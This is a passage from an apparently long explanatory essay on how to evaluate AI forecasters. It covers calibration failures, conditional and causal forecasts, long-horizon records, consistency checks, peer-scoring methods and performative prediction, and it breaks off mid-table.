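Suppose an epidemic is growing fast, and one model sets its 90th percentile at 2,000 cases a day while another sets it at 20,000. If the epidemic falls to 500 cases a day, the first model's penalty is 150 and the second's is 1,950. If it grows to 20,000, the penalties are 16,200 and 0. The higher figure is the better forecast whenever continued growth has more than a 10% chance, but it scores much worse each time growth stops.

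Merrill and colleagues next simulated 50 epidemics that each grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought it down. The models saw only unlabelled numbers from the period of growth. The correlation with capability was −0.62. In a control where linear growth preceded the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61, so the effect requires accelerating growth before the crash.

But growth ended in all 50 epidemics, so a forecaster who allowed that it might continue scores worse on a test like this, even if that was reasonable. Scoring forecasters only after disasters has the same flaw. Merrill and colleagues found similar correlations for COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those examples because the trend had broken. They acknowledge that such examples cannot show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

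The measles data are more convincing because they include every season with adequate data from 1928 to 1962, severe or not. The correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the effect at 20 weeks. In other cases, the models seemed to have relevant knowledge but not use it. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

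A later study by much of the same team, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), complicates these findings. More capable models did better on numerical Freeciv questions at every horizon up to 150 turns, although the May study went up to 210 turns and used different questions. The models' upper percentiles were also usually too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time at 150 turns and 82% of the time for measles at 20 weeks.

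Both studies could be right about measles if the models' forecasts were usually too low but sometimes far too high, since a few enormous errors can dominate an average measured in cases. It is still unsettled whether greater capability hurts long-range forecasts in Freeciv. In practice, a forecast's horizon should count as part of the kind of question. An ordinary record of yes-or-no questions could also miss the problem entirely, because a single threshold doesn't show how far off the rest of the distribution is. On such questions about the same Freeciv games, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of +0.45.

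### A model's confidence in its own abilities

Predicting its own success is another unfamiliar task for an AI. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes and spaces (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model had to choose conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then tried to settle them all.

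Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%. It solved nine (10.3%), with proofs or counterexamples checked by computer.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
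| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50% and far worse than the 0.093 for always giving the true success rate. The model's choice of conjectures doesn't explain this, because a forecaster that is calibrated at every stated probability stays calibrated when the questions it puts below 50% are dropped. The request may have worsened the score somewhat, though, because the model had to list 100 conjectures and could not give any of them less than 50%.

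The probabilities were still useful for ranking. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, there was a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one a higher probability. It solved 24% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with 7% of the others. This evidence is weaker than a sample of 87 conjectures might suggest, because five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument.

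Predictions of experimental results can fail in the same way. In the biology study by Igoe and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had some discrimination but was poorly calibrated. Their own small model stayed calibrated in a new field but lost its discrimination.

So calibration and discrimination can each carry over without the other, and it matters which one a user needs. A laboratory that can test only ten of 100 compounds mainly needs a good ranking. The health service has to know whether one risk is above or below 0.2%, so it needs an accurate probability.

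Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. Anyone with the table above could correct the model's 80% to about 40%. But that correction required 87 attempts at the new kind of problem, and there might be only one new treatment.

### "If it happens" and "if we do it"

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins an election. Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. The institute is working on a better measurement.

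Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision maker's question. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors give a new treatment to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment halves the risk of death, from 20% to 10% in severe cases and from 2% to 1% in mild ones.

| | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| Patients who receive the treatment | 8.2% |
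| Patients who do not receive it | 5.6% |
| All patients, if doctors treated everyone | 5.5% |
| All patients, if doctors treated no one | 11% |

If 8.2% of treated patients and 5.6% of untreated ones die, an AI that forecasts those rates is perfectly calibrated. The treatment halves the risk of death, but treated patients die more often because they were sicker to begin with. A reader who saw only the forecasts might conclude that the treatment kills people. Statisticians write $P(Y\mid X)$ for the probability of $Y$ if $X$ happens, and $P(Y\mid\text{do}(X))$ for the probability of $Y$ if somebody makes $X$ happen.

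An ordinary track record can test only forecasts of what follows if $X$ happens, and only when $X$ does happen. A randomised trial can measure a drug's effect because chance decides who receives it, but nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to measure the effect of the result.

The experts Alexander consulted suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the hospital, the AI could forecast severe and mild cases separately. It would then correctly find that the treatment lowers the risk from 20% to 10% in severe cases and from 2% to 1% in mild ones. People would struggle to forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but an AI could do it easily. The method still fails if it leaves out a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. At least one company already does something similar, according to Alexander, but no study has tested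 how well it works.

Games are one way to test it, because a player can return to a saved game and change one thing. In an earlier paper also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved Freeciv games, turned one civilization into a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and let the games continue. They present this as a demonstration rather than a full test.

In the November study, Lee and colleagues stopped eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random events. This let them compare a forecast with a good estimate of the true probability instead of a single outcome. For conditional questions, they told the models one fact about the next 30 turns (for example, that two civilizations had gone to war) and counted only the replays in which that fact was true.

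When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new fact did not improve their forecasts. Most of the error was already in their initial forecasts. A forecaster that knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have easily beaten every model.

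The models did better on a causal question in a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked for the number of new infections. Of 23 models, 22 beat their own earlier forecasts for the same epidemic without a vaccine, so they made some use of the information. But the question was easy, because the prompt gave the vaccine's effectiveness and nothing else influenced who got it.

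Alexander accepts that forecasting is harder in the real world than in Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ between the two. That seems a fair starting assumption, though a simulated hospital would contain only the side effects its programmers had thought of.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A good general forecasting record has been a poor guide to how well a forecaster predicts AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists other examples.

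| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
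| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Knowing the subject seems to have helped more than a superforecaster's record on other subjects. (The long-run tournament covered in the next section had similar misses.) But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, so they were mainly wrong about what AI can do and how fast it sells.

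Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think there is a problem. A good argument for their view is that the misses are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten advances a 10% chance. If the advances are independent, the chance of all ten happening is one in ten billion. If they all depend on whether AI progress speeds up, the chance could be as high as one in ten, and a calibrated forecaster will sometimes have a year like that.

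Todd's account of his own mistakes fits this. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so this approach made his forecasts too low on many measures at once, though it may still have been sensible.

An older Metaculus analysis shows that a short record is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, a score critics had described as close to chance. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation treated the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty was probably larger. Metaculus also warned that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee a good forecast on any particular one.

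A shared cause becomes a weaker excuse each time forecasters err in the same direction. Alexander says that they have underestimated AI every year. If each year independently had a 10% chance of being surprising, the chance of three surprising years in a row would be one in 1,000. Forecasters could also have learned from the earlier years, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025. The evidence for a real bias is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a handful of years rather than dozens of separate questions.

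Correcting for the bias is harder than noticing it, because forecasts can err in either direction. Open Philanthropy (2016) describes widespread over-optimism in the early decades of AI. In 1957, for example, the pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Someone who raised every forecast about AI to make up for recent misses would have done badly in those decades, and would also have overestimated the effect on jobs in 2026. Recent forecasters of AI gave too little weight to a growing trend, while the models that forecast Brazilian prices gave too much weight to one. We can't tell from a record made in calmer times which mistake a forecaster will make.

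### Whether forecasting skill travels

Some forecasting skill probably does carry over. Looking up a base rate, noticing that a deadline is short and changing one's mind by the right amount are useful on almost any subject. Training on a narrow set of examples can also teach something general. Paleka and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, contains many dog breeds, yet programs trained on it learn features that are useful for other pictures. But in 2025 they saw little evidence that forecasting benchmarks worked the same way.

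The November study tested 24 models on a city simulator, simulated epidemics and the game Freeciv, which have little in common with news questions. Its ranking of the models agreed closely with Metaculus's leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.90) and with Prophet Arena, which uses live market questions (0.86), but much less with ForecastBench (0.37). Much of the agreement probably reflects general capability, since more capable models tend to do better on all these tests. After adjusting for capability, Lee and colleagues could no longer rule out that the remaining correlations were zero. Someone who only wants to choose the better of two models may not care why the rankings agree.

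But the better model may still not be good enough. On city questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rates, but none did on similar questions about Freeciv. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the base rates came from other simulated games that the models had not seen. For the epidemics without a vaccine, however, Lee and colleagues used a reference calculated from just the numbers in the prompt and some textbook equations, and only seven models beat it.

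The models were particularly bad at forecasting rare events. In the city simulator, events with true probabilities of 5% or less had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated these probabilities less. A forecaster that overestimates most small risks can still underestimate the few to which it gives its lowest probabilities, so these results don't show that the health service's 0.1% is probably too high.

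A developer can estimate how well skill carries over by leaving out one kind of question at a time, predicting the AI's score on it from the other kinds, and checking the prediction. Suppose the record covers eight kinds of questions. The AI beats the base rates by 0.04 on average, and this improvement varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 0.03. If a ninth kind is like a random draw from the same population, and the improvements follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for it is

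$$0.04\pm2.36\times0.03\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac18},$$

or from about −0.04 to 0.12. The number that matters here is eight, not the number of forecasts. A million more forecasts about the same eight kinds would hardly narrow the range, while twelve more kinds with the same variation would put its lower end at about −0.02. Even that range applies only if the new treatment is no stranger, compared with the questions on the record, than those questions are compared with each other.

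## Questions that resolve late or never

A developer can test whether an AI's forecasting skill carries over to medicine by waiting for some medical questions to resolve, but testing whether it carries over to long-range forecasts takes as long as the forecasts themselves. No AI forecaster in use today is ten years old, so none has a ten-year live record.

### How a live record fills up

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 forecasts on one day, half about questions that resolve in three months and half about questions that resolve in ten years. Its Brier score will turn out to be 0.12 on the three-month questions and 0.22 on the ten-year ones. If testers leave out the ten-year questions until they resolve, they will see a score of 0.12 for almost a decade, although the average over all 1,000 forecasts is 0.17.

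Superforecasters also earned their name on questions that would resolve soon, about events that seemed to have a 10–90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournament organisers chose such questions because they wanted rapid feedback. Tetlock and his colleagues expect superforecasters' advantage to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how fast.

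Counting slow questions as soon as they resolve is worse than leaving them out. "Will X happen by 2036?" can resolve early only as yes. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years. The table compares an honest forecaster with one who says 90% every time.

| Time since forecast | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier score for 20% | Brier score for 90% |
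|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 44 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 106 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 200 | 800 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Some questions, such as whether an event will happen by a given date, can resolve early only as yes. Until that date, a track record that counts only resolved questions will make a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low. The bias is reversed for questions such as "Will this drug still be on sale in 2036?", which can resolve early only as no.

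Testers can avoid the bias without waiting ten years by asking for a probability for each year. In this example the honest forecaster would give each event about a 2.2% chance in the first year, and the same in each later year if it had not happened yet. It would expect 44 events in the first two years, which is how many there were, and the other 956 questions would also count in its favour. But this tests only the years that have passed, so an AI that was right about a drug's first two years could still be wrong about its eighth.

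Short-term questions also make a forecaster who never predicts change look nearly as good as an accurate one. The forecaster described earlier, who says 0% every year to a 2% risk, gets an average Brier score of 0.0200 over many one-year questions, while one who correctly says 2% gets 0.0196. Over 25 years the chance of change grows to about 40%, so saying 0% scores 0.40 and giving the correct probability scores 0.24. By the sample-size formula used earlier, showing that the accurate forecaster is better would take about 1,500 independent one-year questions, but only about 48 with a 25-year horizon. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* adds that people who practise on short-term questions may learn to expect little change, which is a good habit over months but may be a bad one over decades.

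By the time the slow questions resolve, the developer will probably have replaced the system that answered them. Ten-year records completed in 2036 will describe AIs from 2026. They would still be useful, because they would show whether the systems with the best short-run scores also did best on ten-year questions.

### Whether short-run accuracy lasts

The largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run forecasts is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered human extinction and other catastrophes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the 169 participants earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

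By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

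| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

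Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than an educated sample of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Three years may have been too short for predicting change to make forecasts more accurate.

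The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' track records so far therefore can't settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists about extinction.

This result is about beliefs, not long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure for 2100. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%. Two forecasters with good short-run records say 4% and 6%, and two with poor records say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so short-run accuracy and belief are uncorrelated, even though the forecasters with good records are closer to the truth. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of each person's accuracy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. When the next batch of questions resolves in 2030, researchers will be able to compare short-run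 accuracy with accuracy over eight years.

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 people for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

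| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear experts clearly beat both the no-change rule and the base rate. The base rate was hard to beat because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what happened, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no significant difference. Accuracy also faded more slowly on the topic where experts had a short-range advantage. This is the most direct evidence that short-run skill can last, but it comes from only two topics.

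The nuclear result is also fragile. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. The study also can't show how well people judge probabilities as small as 0.1%, because the forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and they answered zero 65% of the time.

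Comparing average scores at different horizons can be misleading. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists log their predictions, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. The long-range forecasts scored better because people asked different questions about the distant future and gave more confident answers, not because it is easier to predict. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would have scored 0.138 and 0.118, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the mix of questions. A fair comparison would track forecasts on the same questions as their resolution dates approach.

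Older predictions are little help. *How feasible is long range forecasting* cites a search through past long-range forecasting exercises that found many forecasts too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was hard to find, and few forecasts included a probability.

### Early indicators

If the outcome is ten years away, the health service can look for an earlier event that would change the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives the new treatment a 0.1% chance of disaster and another gives it 3.2%. The health service asks both how likely blood tests are to show signs of liver stress in the first year. The first forecaster says 1% and the second says 20%.

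If the tests show liver stress, the odds shift 20-fold towards the second forecaster. If they don't, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so it would take eleven such independent clean results to shift them tenfold. Good news from early indicators therefore tends to add up slowly, much as clean cases do in the rule of three.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about the indicators. Even when forecasters disagree about them, the method relies on an untested link between the indicators and the eventual outcome. The second forecaster could be right about the liver and wrong that liver stress leads to disaster, or the drug could pass every liver test and damage the heart. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest small naval clashes as a warning sign of a war between great powers, but someone who predicts clashes well may not know how a clash turns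 into a war. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

### Consistency checks

The consistency tests suggested earlier for small probabilities need no outcomes, so they also work for forecasts about 2036. The tester writes several logically related questions, puts them to the AI separately, and checks whether the answers obey the laws of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it.

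Suppose an AI gives a 50% chance that regulators will add a liver warning to a drug by 2031. If they do, it gives a 40% chance that they will go on to withdraw the drug by 2036. Asked separately, it gives a 30% chance that both things will happen. The answers should multiply, and 50% of 40% is 20%. If the AI had to trade at its own prices, a bettor could make these three trades with it:

- Sell it a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if both things happen.
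- Buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if a withdrawal follows the warning, with a refund if there is no warning.
- Buy two fifths of a ticket on the warning for 20 cents, which pays 40 cents if the warning comes.

| What happens | Ticket on both | Ticket with refund | Ticket on warning | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | +30¢ | 0 | −20¢ | 10¢ |
| Warning, no withdrawal | +30¢ | −40¢ | +20¢ | 10¢ |
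| Warning and withdrawal | −70¢ | +60¢ | +20¢ | 10¢ |

The AI loses ten cents whatever happens, so at least one of its three forecasts must be wrong. The check does not reveal which.

Paleka and colleagues ran ten such checks on forecasters built on language models from 2024, then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

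| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) lies within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording the question does not change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

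The checks on conditional probabilities were excellent guides to accuracy, while some simpler checks were useless on news questions. One reason may be that a forecaster can pass the simple checks by always answering 50%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite then add up to 100%, and rewording a question doesn't change the answer. But this forecaster fails the first check in the table, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

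Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better on both. A model's error rate on MMLU had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, so the best consistency checks did add some information beyond general ability. However, the comparison covered few forecasters and excluded any that did worse than always predicting 50%.

Consistency is also easy to improve without improving accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together better. It became more consistent on the checks it adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and its Brier score did not reliably improve. If developers trained models to pass these checks, passing them could stop being a sign of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which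 will then show whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

The health service would need a stricter standard than theirs. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $p'$, their measure of the guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')}+\sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right),$$

and a forecaster fails if $V$ is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. An AI could give a 0.1% chance of disaster and a 98.3% chance of no disaster and still pass, although the second answer implies a risk of 1.7%.

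Another check, particularly useful for long horizons, is to ask the AI for the same risk over different periods. If a risk has the same probability $f$ every year, its probability over $T$ years is $1-(1-f)^T$. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63% over a century. People who average the years instead will say 1% for the century as well. The health service could ask the AI for the risk of disaster in the first year alone. If the answer is 0.1% again, either the AI has a reason to think that all the danger comes in the first year or its ten-year figure is wrong, because a steady 0.1% a year would add up to about 1%, five times the threshold.

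Consistency checks may not catch an AI's mistaken judgment that a molecule is harmless, because its low probabilities for liver damage, safety warnings and withdrawal from the market could all be consistent with one another.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Consistency checks test one forecaster's answers for contradictions. Other methods compare different forecasters' answers and are designed to reward each forecaster most for answering honestly.

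In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, splits them into separate groups, and rewards each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best prediction of that median is their own best guess at the truth. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on ten questions about the following month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised some people prizes for accuracy and others prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

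| Group | People | Median error (standardised, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the panel were almost exactly as accurate as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly but significantly worse on a second measure, which used each forecast's whole range and not only its midpoint.

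These are good results, but the experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match their forecasts had good reason to research the truth. No panel would have that incentive for a question about the year 2100.

Karger and colleagues show how rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer could go wrong. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they could also all do a quick web search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, their best choice is to do it too, so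 the method needs at least a few forecasters who are known to care about the truth.

A forecaster may also hold back information that the others lack. Suppose she has found an important article in an obscure language, and each person in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it. If 50 people search independently, the chance that they all miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so she should use it. If the other group were 50 copies of one AI running the same searches, they would all find it or all miss it. The chance that they all miss it would stay at 90%, and she would do better to ignore the article.

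Peer prediction is an older method that uses a statistical model of how people's information is related. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each reviewer's study gives a warning sign 80% of the time if the drug is harmful and 20% if it is safe. A reviewer who sees a warning should think it 68% likely that a second reviewer will see one too. The organiser therefore turns a report of "warning" into a 68% forecast that the second reviewer will report a warning, and a report of "no warning" into a 32% forecast of the same event. The organiser then scores the forecast against what the second reviewer reports.

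If the second reviewer is honest, the first gets an expected Brier score of 0.218 for honesty and 0.347 for lying (lower is better). But if both reviewers say "warning" every time without looking at their studies, they do better, scoring 0.102. Later versions try to reduce the reward for such empty agreement, usually by comparing reports across many separate tasks.

In the psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of doctors say that a class of drugs will prove harmful, and the typical prediction was 15%. That answer scores $\ln(0.30/0.15)\approx0.69$, while "not harmful" scores $\ln(0.70/0.85)\approx-0.19$. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so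 they expect their honest answer to beat the average prediction. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.) Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. But an honest opinion can still be mistaken, and a hundred copies of one AI that all give the same answer, and all predict that they will, score $\ln 1=0$ whether they are right or wrong.

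### A later forecast in place of the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs to see the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the final forecast stands in for the outcome when the market pays everyone else. If the final forecast is $r$, a forecaster who moved the market from $q_0$ to $q_1$ earns

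$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose someone raises the probability of a side effect from 10% to 20%. If the final forecast is 30%, she earns 0.13. If it is 5%, she loses 0.08. The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth if the person making it has seen many pieces of information that she has not, and her own forecast can then do little to sway him. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that when enough people forecast between her and the final forecaster, her best strategy is to report honestly, as long as everyone else does. If everyone repeats the same number, $q_1=q_0$ and nobody earns anything, so this market doesn't reward empty agreement, whereas basic peer prediction can.

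The proof assumes that once the true answer is fixed, each forecaster's information is independent of everyone else's. Suppose five forecasters each read a different study of a drug, each study is right 80% of the time, and all five find harm. Starting from even odds, the odds of harm are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. If all five read the same study, the odds are only 4 to 1, and a market that treated the five forecasters as independent would report a probability of 99.9% instead of the correct 80%. The paper leaves experiments with real forecasters to future work.

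### When forecasters agree in error

The common objection to all these methods of scoring forecasters against each other is that they reward agreement, even on something false. The olympiad forecasts show how much this could matter. A forecaster in 2022 might have given a 50% chance to the AI gold medal that superforecasters thought 2.3% likely. The table shows the Brier score against the actual result, and the squared distance from the superforecasters' figure as a simple form of reciprocal scoring.

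| Forecast | Scored against superforecasters | Scored against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0 | 0.955 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.004 | 0.835 |
| 50% | 0.228 | 0.250 |

Reciprocal scoring would have ranked the three forecasts in exactly the wrong order. The superforecasters were at least different people who could have disagreed, whereas copies of one AI share their training data and blind spots, and an organiser can create a thousand of them in a minute.

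One reply is to make the forecasters' information more independent. The organiser can give each AI different documents and hide the others' forecasts, but this doesn't remove errors that the copies learned in training. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) go further and use evidence to settle the question. Traders in their market can submit evidence as well as probabilities. When enough evidence has accumulated, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. This suits the paper's main example, which of two language models is better at a task, because each piece of evidence is a test question that anyone can try. For a question about a drug's tenth year, though, the evidence doesn't exist yet. Hossain and colleagues also propose having a language model check the evidence by default, which could reintroduce the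 shared errors.

Scoring some of the questions against real outcomes is another reply. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is $q$, expects everyone else to say $m$, and knows that there is a probability $\lambda$ of being scored on the outcome and not on the others' forecasts. Under squared-error scoring, the best report is

$$p=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)m.$$

Suppose every forecaster privately believes 3.2%, but they all say 0.1%. If 10% of questions are scored against the outcome and the rest against the consensus, each forecaster's best answer is now 0.41%. Once everyone says 0.41%, the best answer rises again, and it keeps rising until it reaches 3.2%. Even rare checks can therefore break up a dishonest consensus. But this works only if forecasters can't tell which questions will be checked, and they can guess that a ten-year question won't be. The scheme also wouldn't help if they all sincerely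 believed 0.1% and were wrong.

Using varied models partly solves that problem. The earlier formula for questions that share a cause also applies to forecasters that share errors. Ten equally good models are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.8. Testers can estimate the correlation from resolved questions, and should do so before they treat agreement between two companies' systems as a second opinion. But the estimate will come mostly from questions that resolve quickly, where each system can search for fresh news. On a question about 2050, the models may have little to go on except the same published speculation, so their errors could be much more alike.

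## Predictions that change the outcome, and predictors with aims of their own

The proofs about scoring rules assume that a forecast does not affect the event it is about. Forecasts that people act on often do. Suppose hospitals stockpile a drug whenever an AI warns of a shortage, and the stockpiling makes a shortage more likely. If the AI announces a probability $p$, the chance of a shortage becomes

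$$f(p)=0.2+0.5p.$$

Researchers call this performative prediction. Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after people hear it, because announcing it makes the chance $0.2+0.5\times0.4$, which is 40%. Such a forecast is self-consistent.

The Brier score does not reward it. The expected loss from announcing $p$ is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2+(1-f(p))\,p^2=0.2+0.1p,$$

so the best announcement is 0%.

| Announced | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss (nats) |
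|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | infinite |
| 18% | 29% | 0.218 | 0.638 |
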